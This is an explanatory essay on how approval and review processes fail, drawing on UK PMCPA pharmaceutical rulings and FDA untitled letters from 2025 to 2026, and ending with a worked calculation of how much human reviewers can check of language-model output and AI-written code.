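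The figure of 62 out of 64 counts faults in the approval process. The case report does not establish how many of the items would have misled a doctor, and there may have been very few. The Panel still ruled that Otsuka had breached Clause 2, which it reserves for conduct that discredits the industry or reduces confidence in it, citing the scale of the errors and the number of items used before final certification. It rejected the allegation of a cover-up for lack of evidence, although the first internal report of the problem dated from 12 December, two months after the congress, and Otsuka could not explain the delay. While the case was open, an employee reported that staff had used five more items without certificates, some of which needed them, at a congress in Stockholm that June.

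The same complaint concerned an old advertisement for Otsuka's schizophrenia drug Abilify Maintena, which appeared in the printed programme of a congress in Nice in March 2018. A signatory had certified it in January 2014, and Otsuka had withdrawn it in March 2017. But a copy remained in an online library that held both current material for the national offices and archived material. A new employee in France asked for an advertisement, and a European colleague directed them to the library, where they found this one. Either before or soon after a UK colleague pointed out that it had been withdrawn, the French employee sent it to the congress's agency. They then sent a replacement. The agency's email suggested that it had accepted the replacement, but the deadline for changes had passed and the agency printed the first version, which described a four-year-old product as "new" and lacked the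 required safety information.

The advertisement ran even though several people in this chain did the right thing. Otsuka had relied on an informal understanding that national offices would get local approval for anything they took from the library. It closed the library that month and reopened it in June with only current material, each item watermarked with a warning that it needed local approval. Unlike the watermark, removing the old files doesn't depend on someone reading a warning.

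### Signatures on out-of-date safety information

UK promotional material must carry prescribing information, a short summary of a medicine's uses, side effects, precautions and other essentials. The prescribing information must agree with the summary of product characteristics (SPC), the longer official account of the medicine. A company typically prepares and certifies the prescribing information as a separate item and attaches it to many pieces, so a mistake in it is repeated across them. Whenever the SPC changes, someone has to tell the people who maintain the prescribing information, and they have to revise it, have it certified and replace the old version wherever it appears.

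This chain failed for four years at Theramex, a company that sells hormone treatments for the menopause. In September 2024, a group of employees complained that the company had no proper process for updating prescribing information. PMCPA's *CASE/0303/09/24 EMPLOYEES v THERAMEX* gives the dates for the Evorel range of hormone patches. The sequence for one of these patches, Evorel Conti, was as follows.

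| Date | Change to the SPC | Prescribing information |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Updated safety information on breast cancer risk | |
| January 2022 | | New version certified without the breast cancer update |
| May 2022 | New warnings on hereditary angioedema (a swelling disorder) and on use with certain hepatitis C drugs | |
| June 2023 | New company address | New version certified with the new address but neither safety update |
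| October 2024 | | New version certified with the breast cancer update but not the hepatitis C warning |

Theramex accepted that all of these SPC changes required a change to the prescribing information. In June 2023, somebody signed a document that gave the company's new address correctly but left out a breast cancer safety update that was nearly three years old. The certificates were always less than two years apart, so the Code's limit on how long a certificate lasts did not prevent the omission. The prescribing information also did not mention breast tenderness until October 2024, although the SPC had listed it as a very common side effect since at least September 2020.

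A signatory who compared the prescribing information with the SPC line by line should have noticed the gaps. Most likely, nobody made that comparison, and signatories checked only the changes they had been told about. The employees claimed that the regulatory department held all the correspondence about SPC changes and did not share it, even with medical colleagues. The Panel checked only three sections of each SPC, because a full check was not feasible, but still found omissions that Theramex had not reported in its response.

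Theramex had a written procedure, "Management of Regulatory Notifications", issued in 2022. The Panel called it "notably brief" and found that it contained no timelines or deadlines. Without deadlines, a manager could not use it to identify overdue updates. A different company held the licence for another product, Intrarosa. Theramex told the PMCPA that it had asked that company for the SPC changes and received none. Theramex could supply only two versions of the SPC, and the Panel objected to its failure to keep the rest. The company therefore had no way to check text against the missing versions.

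The case also involved two studies with no certified protocol. Clause 8.3 of the Code requires a certificate for the protocol of an observational study of a medicine. Theramex had funded one study that had no protocol. For the other, an independent review board had approved the protocol, but no signatory at Theramex had certified it. The board may have been more demanding than a signatory, but it was not checking the protocol against the Code.

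Some of the employees' most serious claims were that senior leaders pushed them to meet short deadlines, with compliance as an afterthought, and that someone had suggested blaming the certifying signatory if problems arose. The Panel had no further evidence for either claim and did not uphold them. Theramex said it was unaware of anyone raising the complaint's concerns internally. The Panel was concerned that a group of employees had felt strongly enough to go to an outside body, but it based its ruling on the weak procedures. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens without a reliable flow of reference information, but not that pressure on signatories caused the omissions.

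The Panel found 13 breaches in total, including one of Clause 2, and reported the company to the Code of Practice Appeal Board. The board has an independent lawyer as its chair, and most of its members come from outside the industry. In May 2025, Theramex's representatives told the board that the failures reflected deeper problems in the company's processes and governance, and described the improvements it was making. The board asked for a senior representative to return with the results of an external audit and a dated action plan. That meeting was postponed from December to February. On 28 January 2026, Theramex announced that it would no longer accept the PMCPA's jurisdiction, and it did not attend the meeting.

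The board reprimanded the company anyway. In PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Theramex HQ UK Ltd* (2026), posted in April, it called the departure a failure to take responsibility and required Theramex to undergo an audit if it ever asks to rejoin. The MHRA is now solely responsible for policing the company's advertising. In Fierce Pharma's *Theramex exits self-regulatory body after ‘systemic’ compliance failures*, a Theramex spokesperson said the company had resolved the matters by April 2025, had commissioned an independent audit, and had concluded that regulation by the MHRA suited it best. The Appeal Board wrote that it had no evidence of any improvement since May 2025, but the company had declined to send any, so this doesn't settle whether the improvements were real. Sandoz left the self-regulatory system in 2023 and Evolus in 2025, so the power to reprimand depends partly on companies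 choosing to stay.

Otsuka Europe had a related failure with Jinarc, a kidney drug. In July 2018, it updated the prescribing information to include patients with more advanced disease and to add abdominal pain as a side effect, and in September it added acute liver failure. According to PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3151/1/19 ANONYMOUS EMPLOYEES v OTSUKA EUROPE*, the November and December versions omitted all three changes, although both had been certified. Otsuka had made these later revisions for administrative reasons (a change of licence holder and a new kind of packaging), and it looks as if someone had started from a copy from before the July update. The company had no central store of current versions and no clear process for writing new ones. It sent the faulty December version to its national offices on 21 December and a corrected one on 10 January. Otsuka said nobody had used the faulty versions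 in external material, and the Panel had no evidence to the contrary.

A reviewer who concentrates on what is supposed to be new, such as the packaging details in the December version, could find it all correct and easily miss this error. In November, a comparison with the September version would have shown three deletions that nobody had asked for. Comparing the December version with the November one would not have shown them, because the three items were already missing.

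Omissions of this kind still occur. In July 2026, PMCPA (2026) announced a Clause 2 breach by AGB Pharma, whose prescribing information for a melatonin product left out information about fertility.

### A printed copy and an expired page

Other cases involve one missed step in a process that otherwise seems to have worked. In February 2018, Tesaro found that seven printed promotional items for its cancer drug Zejula had gone to its sales force without a required check. A signatory had certified the electronic versions, but nobody had compared the printed copies with them. PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3018/2/18 VOLUNTARY ADMISSION BY TESARO* traces the error to an employee who delegated the jobs to a junior colleague, who did not carry out the required steps. The problem emerged when the signatory remarked, on a call with the product's business manager, that the printed items had never arrived for checking.

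Tesaro recalled the items, reviewed them within four working days and reported itself. It also added a second check, when staff archive a job, to match each certificate with its printed item. This would find the same mistake again, but possibly only after distribution, since staff may archive a job later. A rule that the warehouse releases nothing without the second certificate would catch it sooner. A handover also played a part in a small Novartis case. According to PMCPA's *CASE/0816/12/25*, completed in February 2026, the company overlooked the signing of an agreement with a patient organisation while restructuring a team.

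In April 2024, an anonymous complainant noticed that the cancer section of AbbVie's website for health professionals displayed a certification date of May 2020. AbbVie confirmed that the page's approval had expired on 11 May 2023. In its response, printed in PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3891/4/24 COMPLAINANT v ABBVIE*, the company blamed "human error" and called the incident isolated. It said that its approval system sends automatic reminders before material expires, and that its commercial and medical teams run trackers every quarter.

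Those safeguards make "human error" a less satisfying explanation. It could account for one overlooked email, but the page stayed up for more than eleven months after it expired, long enough for about three rounds of the quarterly tracker. Either the page was missing from the tracker's list, or in each round somebody overlooked it or saw it and did nothing. AbbVie recertified the page, checked the rest of the site and retrained its teams. It did not mention taking expired pages down automatically, which would remove the need for anyone to act on a reminder.

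AbbVie's page did little harm because it held only links and no information about any medicine. The Panel found a breach of the two-year rule but cleared AbbVie of failing to maintain high standards. It reached a similar result for Organon in March 2026, where the PMCPA lists only a breach of Clause 8.1, the main certification rule. The Panel appears to distinguish a missing certificate from a company's loss of control over certification. An organisation that counts its own approval failures would benefit from counting the two separately, because a single total would give AbbVie's page of links the same weight as Theramex's missing breast cancer update.

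### What sanctions change

A company in breach must stop the activity, undertake to do everything possible to prevent a similar one, and pay an administrative charge. In 2025, according to the PMCPA, the charge was £5,000 per matter for members of the trade association, or £13,000 after an unsuccessful appeal. The PMCPA says these charges are not fines. After a Clause 2 breach it advertises the case in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, and the company contributes £4,000. The Appeal Board can also order an audit, a corrective statement or the recovery of material, or issue a public reprimand. It can refer the company to the trade association's board for suspension or expulsion. By May 2026, only two of the 119 cases from 2024 had led to any of these further sanctions. Complaints from 2024 took a year on average to complete.

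Sums of this size can't deter a large drug company, so the system depends on publicity and on companies reforming themselves. Mulinari, Davis and Ozieranski (2021), in *Failure of Responsive Regulation*, argue that it can reward companies for only appearing to reform. Their evidence is the case of Astellas, a Japanese company. In February 2014 it brought more than 100 doctors to Milan for what it called an advisory board meeting and paid most of them €1,000 each. A British doctor complained that the meeting had promoted enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug, for a use that regulators had not yet approved.

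Astellas told the PMCPA that it had chosen the doctors for their clinical experience, but the Panel ruled against it in 2015. The company responded with a long list of improvements, including a larger compliance team, new policies, training for signatories and a revised approval process. Then an employee sent the PMCPA an internal email that had asked for doctors who could become "local product champions". Astellas suggested that its staff had forgotten the email, and later blamed a single senior employee and added more compliance measures. Lawyers hired by the headquarters in Japan then found an email showing that very senior managers in Europe had knowingly misled the PMCPA throughout. The trade association suspended Astellas for a year in June 2016 and then for a second year.

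Mulinari and colleagues call this "impression management", meaning an effort to shape what the regulator believes about the facts and the company's commitment to the rules. They argue that a list of compliance measures doesn't prove a company has changed, because a company that hasn't changed can write one too. They add that the companies with the worst cultures may be the best at hiding them, since the PMCPA relies on what companies choose to disclose.

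In support they cite three further rulings against Astellas, two in 2017 and one in 2018. These are weaker evidence than they appear. Some of the conduct began long before the promises (the 2018 case concerned a hospital payment made in 2010), and both 2017 cases began with the company's own admissions, which is what a reformed company should do. Other details support the argument better. Until 2017, Astellas was using promotional material that lacked required safety information, for eight drugs in total. In the 2018 case, the PMCPA found that Astellas had again supplied incomplete information during an investigation, which it had previously been suspended for.

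The company and the authorities had defended themselves before the paper appeared. *The whistleblowing drama behind Astellas's suspension from the ABPI* (Cohen, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2019), a BMJ feature that shares two authors with the paper, reports an Astellas spokesperson as saying that the past mistakes did not reflect the company's culture and that its senior leaders in the UK and Europe had since changed. The PMCPA had recommended expelling the company for at least five years, but the trade association's board decided that the two suspensions were enough, and said that Astellas had made "significant strides" and that the latest case had not put patients at risk. The MHRA told Mulinari and colleagues in 2016 that the PMCPA's investigation had been "transparent and robust" and gave it no reason to intervene. These statements may all be true, but none includes a measurement, such as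 the share of new material that an outside reader found defective before and after the reforms.

Otsuka's later history gives some support to both sides. In September 2016, internal auditors reported a critical weakness in how the company handled SPC changes. Little happened until an outside complaint arrived in June 2018, and Otsuka then left the audits out of its response, according to PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3123/11/18 OTSUKA EMPLOYEE v OTSUKA EUROPE*. The Appeal Board reprimanded the company and sent in auditors, who found that it had also given the board inaccurate information about staff training. This led to a second reprimand. After three re-audits, the last in January 2022, the board saw enough progress to close the matter but was concerned that this had taken four visits. Repeated inspection uncovered a false assurance that the board would otherwise have accepted, without the state prosecutions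 that Mulinari and colleagues would prefer. But inspection on this scale is rare, and the PMCPA carried out only one audit in 2025.

### Failures and the checks that fit them

The companies later adopted some of the checks in the last column, and the others are inferences from the facts of each case. Few of the checks require a more expert reviewer.

| Failure | How it showed | What would have caught it |
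|---|---|---|
| Otsuka used congress items without certificates or certified them late | Staff noticed at the event, and a later review found errors in 62 of 64 job bags | A block on printing and shipping until the certificate exists, and a list of unapproved items some weeks before the event |
| Otsuka's withdrawn advertisement went to print | An employee who had attended the congress noticed it after returning | Removal of withdrawn files from the library that staff draw on |
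| Theramex certified prescribing information that lacked safety updates | Employees complained, and the Panel compared the documents | A full comparison with the current SPC at every certification, and a log of SPC changes with a deadline and an owner for each |
| Otsuka's new version of a text lost earlier updates | The company found the errors after sending the text to its national offices | One master copy, and an automatic comparison of every new version with the one before it, starting with November's |
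| Tesaro distributed printed items that nobody had checked | The signatory mentioned never having seen them | A warehouse rule that nothing leaves without the second certificate |
| AbbVie left a page online after its approval expired | An outsider read the date on the page | Automatic removal on the expiry date |
| Astellas disguised promotion as an advisory meeting and misled the PMCPA about it | A doctor complained, and an employee then supplied an internal email | Access to emails and staff for an investigator who does not report to the managers involved |

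## US enforcement against material that misled readers

The PMCPA's case reports are mostly about how a company approved a piece of material. The US Food and Drug Administration's enforcement letters describe what a piece would lead a patient or doctor to believe, and why the evidence doesn't support that belief. The letters are useful for learning which errors get past trained reviewers, but they offer little insight into how the reviewers missed them.

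### Letters and the net impression

The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) does most of its public enforcement through *untitled letters*. In each one, the office names a promotional piece, quotes the claims it objects to and explains what is wrong with them. Under federal law, false or misleading promotion "misbrands" the drug, and distributing a misbranded drug is illegal, so a misleading brochure can in principle stop the sale of a drug that is otherwise lawful to sell. Within 15 working days, the company has to either argue that it broke no law or list its other pieces with similar claims and explain how it will withdraw them. In a *warning letter*, the office also threatens legal action without further notice, which can mean seizure of the product or an injunction, according to World Pharma Today.

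In both kinds of letter, the FDA judges a piece by what lawyers call its net impression, the overall belief its words, pictures, sound and layout leave in the audience. According to *Gimme Shelter*, the law firm AGG's guide to the 2026 letters, "technically accurate statements may still be misleading" if the presentation as a whole exaggerates benefits or plays down risks.

The FDA objected to Incyte's website for Niktimvo, a drug for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body. Incyte claimed that 75% of people, 59 out of 79, "experienced a response". The figure was correct, but all 59 responses were only partial. Incyte also advertised "fast and lasting responses", although half of the responses lasted 1.9 months or less before the patient got worse, died or started another treatment. The FDA acknowledged that the page defined "partial" and "complete"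 but found this insufficient.

The FDA often decides that a disclosure does not correct a misleading impression. OPDP posted ten untitled letters in the second quarter of 2026, including the one about Niktimvo, according to a list by the law firm Covington. In at least six of them, the FDA acknowledged that the company had included some relevant disclosure, such as the full approved use in small type at the end, but found it insufficient. A reviewer who settles every doubt by asking for a footnote may therefore leave the material misleading.

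### From September 2025 to December 2026

On 9 September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on drug advertising to consumers, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*. The same day, the FDA announced that it was sending "thousands of letters" telling companies to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters about specific advertisements. The "cease-and-desist" letters were a mix of warning and untitled letters, according to Manatt's *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising*. Some went to telehealth companies and to pharmacies that compound their own versions of drugs. The letters went out in the name of the director of the FDA's drug centre instead of the director of OPDP.

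A week later, Levy and Wicks counted 40 untitled letters and 35 warning letters on the FDA's website (*FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*, 2025). By the end of the quarter there were more than 50 of each, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2025).

The table shows the number of untitled letters about prescription drugs. The figures up to September 2025 come from FDA's own list, *Untitled Letters*. Those for the next three quarters come from Covington publications, including *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026). Covington counts letters by posting date.

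| Period | Untitled letters |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| January to August 2025 | 3 |
| September 2025 | 56 |
| October to December 2025 | 4 |
| January to March 2026 | 9 |
| April to June 2026 | 10 |
| July to early December 2026 | at least 4 |

OPDP had issued 21 untitled letters in 2026 by 28 July (Levy and Koblitz, 2026, *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*). At least two more followed. One went to Alar Pharmaceuticals over claims about an unapproved, experimental ketamine drug (RAPS, *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*). Another concerned a promotional segment on breakfast television in which the Olympic athlete Simone Biles discussed the benefits of Arcutis's drug Zoryve but none of its risks (RAPS, *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*). Reviewers can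 approve a spokesperson's talking points, but nobody can review a live interview before it airs.

The elevenfold increase in letters between 2024 and September 2025 mainly reflects how hard the FDA was looking, rather than a comparable decline in drug companies' own review. The agency more or less admitted this when it described its enforcement over the past few decades as "increasingly lax and reactive". It also claimed that misleading advertisements were rare when it sent more than a hundred warning letters a year. That may be true, but the announcement gives no count of misleading advertisements from then or now.

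### Amneal's patient brochure

Alymsys is a biosimilar (a near-copy of an established biological medicine) of the cancer drug Avastin. In a letter dated 31 March 2026, the FDA objected to a patient brochure from its maker, Amneal.

The patient brochure gave a reference for one of the offending claims, that "most side effects will resolve over time". The reference was an American Cancer Society web page about targeted cancer therapies in general. In clinical studies of bevacizumab, the active ingredient, between 8% and 22% of patients stopped taking it because of adverse reactions, and some of its side effects can be fatal. The claim would have passed a check that it had a reference, but a reviewer who opened the reference and looked for this drug should have stopped it.

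Most of the other faults were omissions, which have no references to check. On page five, Amneal correctly asked patients to tell their doctor if they were pregnant or breastfeeding, but did not explain that the drug can harm a fetus or that women should use contraception during treatment and for six months afterwards. Page four described the infusion without mentioning the reactions that may force a doctor to slow or stop it. The opening pages named broad types of cancer but left out which patients the FDA had approved the drug for, and that some of them must take it with chemotherapy.

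A reviewer checking line by line could have passed each of these passages, because what each one said was accurate. To find the omissions, she would have had to take each warning in the prescribing information and look for it in the brochure. She would also have needed judgement, since a patient brochure can't include everything. Amneal included a safety section on page seven, but it gave only the headings of the warnings. It also described several risks in medical terms that patients were unlikely to understand, although it listed some of the most common side effects in plain English.

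The FDA's last complaint, that the omissions made Alymsys look safer and more effective than Avastin, is less convincing. The agency's letter quotes no comparison between the two drugs, and a patient who had never heard of Avastin would be unlikely to make one.

### BioCorRx's home page

Lucemyra, a brand of lofexidine, relieves the symptoms of opioid withdrawal. On its home page, BioCorRx called the drug "the only FDA-approved, non-opioid medicine proven to help" with these symptoms. The FDA pointed out on 27 March 2026 that it had approved other lofexidine products for the same purpose.

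This is a false statement of fact, and a line-by-line reviewer had a fair chance of catching it. But "only" is a claim about every other product on the market, so it can become false on the day a competitor wins approval, even if the words and the reference stay the same. (The FDA did not mention BioCorRx's source for the claim or when anyone last checked it.) A reviewer would need a current list of approved products, and somebody would have to recheck the claim whenever that list changed.

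The second fault was in how the page displayed the risks. Visitors could read at once that Lucemyra had a "demonstrated safety profile in studies", but they had to click on a header to see any of the risks. If the reviewers had received the page as a document with that section already open, they would have seen the benefits and risks together, each with its reference, and could have approved all of it in good conscience. They would have seen the problem only by opening the page as a visitor does. Otsuka's signatories, who had to judge a congress banner from a photograph, were in a similar position.

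BioCorRx also failed to file the page with the FDA on Form 2253 when it first published it. A publishing system that required proof of filing would have prevented this, but reading the page more carefully would not have. The missing form doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the page, though a company that skips the last step of the process may have skipped others.

### Johnson & Johnson's television advertisement

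Tremfya treats ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. Thirteen seconds into a television advertisement for the drug, viewers read that "~1 out of 2 patients" were in clinical remission after one year and after two years. Within five seconds, the advertisement was showing other results.

A reviewer who checked the one-year figure against the prescribing information would have found it there. In the main trial, 45% of patients on one dose and 50% on another were in remission at week 44. But the FDA explained in its letter of 6 February 2026 that only patients who had already responded to 12 weeks of treatment could enter that trial. About 62% and 61% of patients had responded in the two earlier studies that supplied the trial, so the remission rates leave out the roughly 38% and 39% who had not.

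The FDA did not calculate what the figure would be for everyone who starts treatment, but a rough estimate is easy:

0.62 × 0.45 ≈ 0.28 and 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

On this estimate, about three in ten patients are in remission after a year, compared with the five in ten that viewers would have understood. The same calculation gives about one in five for "endoscopic remission" (a bowel lining that looks healthy through a camera), which the advertisement put at one in three. These estimates assume that nobody who had failed to respond by week 12 went into remission later. Some may have, so the true figures could be higher.

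The two-year claim came from an extension study that enrolled an even narrower group of patients from the main trial, again selected because they were doing well. Putting "1 year and 2 years" side by side suggests that the same half of all patients stayed well throughout.

Of the three pieces, this one was the most likely to pass a conscientious line-by-line review. The number was correct and came from the best available source, a text the FDA itself had approved. A doctor who reads the prescribing information can see how the trial selected its patients, but a viewer has only a few seconds and no such context. The reviewer had to ask "half of which patients?", and a form for checking only whether the claim matches its reference doesn't prompt that question. The advertisement also left out the warning that Tremfya may weaken the immune system's ability to fight infections. That omission was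 easier to find because the warning appears in the Medication Guide, the official leaflet for patients, under the heading "What is the most important information I should know".

### What the letters leave out

The FDA did not describe or ask about the company's internal review in any of these three letters. It asked which other pieces made similar claims and how the company would withdraw them, but not who had approved the piece it cited. The letters would read the same whether the reviewers missed the fault, objected and were overruled, accepted the risk, or never saw the piece, though each of these calls for a different remedy.

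At the end of the process, on 29 June, the FDA told BioCorRx that the company appeared to have "addressed the violations", but did not mention any change to how BioCorRx approves its web pages. The FDA used the same sentence for Amneal (FDA) and Johnson & Johnson (FDA). Under the PMCPA's system, by contrast, Theramex had to answer for its procedures as well as its documents.

Repeated letters are more informative, because after the first one the reviewers know what the FDA objects to. OPDP's letters from the first quarter of 2026, as Covington summarises them, include several companies that had heard from the agency recently. ARS Pharmaceuticals received a letter in September 2025 about its adrenaline nasal spray, Neffy, and another in January about similar claims. BeOne's letter that month concerned a television advertisement for the leukaemia drug Brukinsa with the line "See your future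 clearly again". In May the FDA objected to a second Brukinsa advertisement, which ended with the same line. (BeOne may have made both before it received the first letter.)

ImmunityBio's record is the worst of these. In September 2025 and again in January 2026, the FDA sent untitled letters about how its subsidiary promoted Anktiva, a bladder cancer drug. In March, the FDA sent a warning letter about a television advertisement and a podcast. On the podcast, the company's executive chairman said of the drug that "it actually can treat all cancers". The FDA had approved it only for one form of bladder cancer and only in combination with another treatment. ImmunityBio had not filed the podcast with the FDA. It seems more likely that no committee had the chance to review the claim than that a functioning committee approved it, but Covington's summary of the letter doesn't confirm either.

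Even repeated letters don't prove that a company's reviewers are careless. By late 2025 the FDA had closed its September letters about Photofrin, a light-activated cancer drug, and Amvuttra, a heart and nerve drug, and in 2026 it objected to other material for both drugs. A company may correct every piece the FDA has named without changing the process that produced them, or it may have decided, after taking legal advice, that the FDA is wrong.

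### The dispute over the letters

Many lawyers think the FDA is often wrong. Their firms advise drug companies, so they have an interest in the question, but some of their objections are specific enough to check.

In February 2026, the FDA objected to a video in which Novo Nordisk claimed that its diabetes drug Ozempic had "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class. The agency thought this implied that Ozempic was superior. It also complained that the character representing Ozempic wore a bright orange shirt while a character representing its rivals wore dull grey. Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026) contrasts the objection to the "most FDA-approved uses" claim with a 2005 warning letter about the allergy drug Zyrtec, in which the FDA expressly accepted the claim that no other antihistamine "is approved to treat more allergies"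 because it was true.

Sidley's lawyers argue that the First Amendment strongly protects truthful commercial speech, and that the FDA needs evidence before it objects to what a true statement might imply. They doubt that it has any, but they also describe an OPDP experiment that partly supports the agency. Participants watched or read advertisements for a fictitious drug, and a comparison of approved uses made them think the drug worked better. The effect was significant for video, the format of Novo Nordisk's advertisement, but not for print. The experiment makes the FDA's reading plausible, though it can't show how viewers understood Novo Nordisk's advertisement.

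A reviewer who knew the Zyrtec letter and passed the Ozempic claim had made a reasonable prediction about the FDA, which then changed its position. The claim may count as a defect if the standard is to avoid misleading people, since some viewers probably concluded that Ozempic works better than its rivals, but it was not a defect under the FDA's published position at the time. An organisation that measures its reviewers needs to decide which standard it is using, or it will record some of the FDA's reversals as its reviewers' mistakes.

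Levy and Koblitz complain instead that some letters are too trivial to matter. They call the two from July 2026 "filler" and suspect that the FDA has an internal quota, although their only evidence is the steady pace of the letters and how thin the cases are. One was about Viatris advertising the TOBI Podhaler, an inhaled antibiotic for people with cystic fibrosis, as something patients could use "in the car" or "anywhere". The other was about Sanofi writing to doctors about preventing "RSV disease" with Beyfortus, which the FDA had approved only for preventing RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract. Another firm, AGG, took both letters seriously and treated them as examples of "core compliance risks" in *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter*.

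The Podhaler case seems less trivial than the Sanofi one. Sanofi's emails included the full approved use and went to health professionals, so it is hard to see who would have been harmed. The Podhaler's official instructions call for good lighting and stable conditions, and a patient who believes the advertisement may prepare a dose in a moving car. Viatris included some of the instructions in the video, but the word "anywhere" contradicts them.

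These objections are a good reason not to treat each letter as proof of a failed review. But they hardly apply to Amneal's irrelevant reference or BioCorRx's false use of "only", because anyone with the documents can confirm those faults without agreeing with the FDA about shirts.

### The FDA's own reading

Companies must send the FDA every promotional piece at first use, but an official may not read it promptly. Levy and Koblitz noticed that the code number on the Podhaler video suggests Viatris had been using it since 2022. They see this as a sign that the FDA is now looking for things to object to. It also suggests that a piece can circulate for about four years before the agency comments. A company therefore can't treat the FDA's silence after a filing as evidence that the material is acceptable, particularly if it dates from years when the agency sent only three to five untitled letters.

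The FDA is handling the volume of drug advertising partly through automation. It announced in September 2025 that it had begun using AI and other software tools to monitor and review advertisements on its own initiative. It did not explain how officials check what the tools flag, and it published no catch rate or false alarm rate for them. False alarms will come to light more often than misses. If a tool flags a sound advertisement and an official sends a letter, the company has 15 working days to explain why the FDA is wrong and a strong incentive to do so, but it has no reason to report a misleading advertisement that the tool missed. A tool would probably also find some faults more easily than others. Software can look for a required warning in a transcript, but to assess Tremfya's "1 out of 2" claim, it would have to work out which patients the trial had excluded.

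Officials still sign the letters, and each of the three from early 2026 has signature lines for a reviewer and a team leader. On the Johnson & Johnson letter, two people signed 38 minutes apart. On the Amneal letter, the team leader entered both signatures 67 seconds apart, the first on the reviewer's behalf. The reviewer had most likely done the work and was away that morning, but the signature page doesn't show this.

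## Choosing what people review and how much each can take on

An organisation that wants people to check a language model's output must first work out how many minutes reviewers can spend on each item. The example below uses assumed figures, which any organisation can replace with its own.

### A capacity calculation

Suppose a model drafts 2,000 answers to customers a day, and a reviewer needs four minutes to check one properly, including opening the source. Checking them all would take about 133 hours a day. The organisation has six reviewers who can each spend five hours a day on review, or 30 hours in total. If they look at everything, each answer gets 54 seconds. To give every answer four minutes, the organisation would need 27 reviewers.

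Alternatively, the six can check 450 answers properly and leave the rest. If they pick the 450 at random and catch 90% of the defects in what they read, they stop only about 20% of all defects (450 ÷ 2,000 × 0.90). They can do much better if software first ranks the answers by how likely each is to be wrong. If 80% of the defects fall in the top 400, reviewers who read those 400 stop 72% of all defects (0.80 × 0.90). Reading all 2,000 answers at 54 seconds each would beat this only if reviewers caught more than 72% of defects at that speed, which seems unlikely when a proper check takes four minutes.

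The reviewers spend the remaining 50 places on answers drawn at random from the other 1,600, to test the ranking. If 2% of answers are defective, and 8 of the day's 40 defects are among the 1,600, a sample of 50 will contain a defect about once every four or five days. If the ranking had stopped working altogether, the sample would contain about one defect a day. One day's sample is therefore weak evidence, but a few weeks of samples would show that the ranking had failed.

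The 72% rests on several assumptions:

- Four minutes is enough for a 90% catch rate. The organisation can't know this until it has tested its reviewers.
- The screen really does put 80% of defects in the top 400. If it manages only half, the reviewers stop 45%.
- The reviewers are as good at catching the defects the screen ranks low as those it ranks high. If software and people both find the same errors easy, the 90% holds for the top 400 and may be too high for the sample, which would then make the screen look better than it is.
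- All defects do equal harm.
- Nobody spends any of the 30 hours on corrections.

The last of these is certainly false. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they check the work of coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs with some independence. The developers said they had to reread the code after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. In the example, the reviewers stop about 29 defective answers in the top 400, and perhaps seven sound ones by mistake. Rereading these 36 answers once corrected, at four minutes each, takes 2.4 hours, or 8% of the day's capacity.

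The organisation also releases about 1,550 answers a day that no person has read. That may be sensible, but the organisation can't then tell customers that a person checks every answer.

### What happens when nobody chooses

Software companies have already encountered this problem. A programmer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

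The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Because it had also grown, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%.

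The median reviewer went on commenting on about three pull requests a month, as before, but the number that he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. So reviewers seem to have kept up the same amount of visible work and absorbed the increase through silent approvals. (A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to write.)

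It is less clear that this did any damage. The share of pull requests that cancelled an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss incidents, slow-growing maintenance problems and undiscovered defects. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may have been stopping few serious errors, which would make them closer to nominal than anyone had supposed. The company had not measured what share of errors reviewers caught before the change, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

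This was a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but the pattern appears elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its output. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

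He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and to decide in advance which changes can be approved without human review. The company they studied eventually started approving some changes automatically. Until a company decides this openly, its reviewers decide for themselves which changes to approve without reviewing them, and the record doesn't show which ones those were.

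### Sorting by harm, and reviewing some things once

A screen that ranks answers only by the chance of an error can send reviewers to answers where a mistake would do little harm. Suppose an answer about opening hours has a 20% chance of being wrong and an answer about a dose has a 1% chance. If wrong opening hours do one unit of harm and a wrong dose does a thousand, the expected harm is 0.2 units for the opening hours and 10 for the dose. Checking the dose is a better use of the four minutes, although it is twenty times less likely to be wrong.

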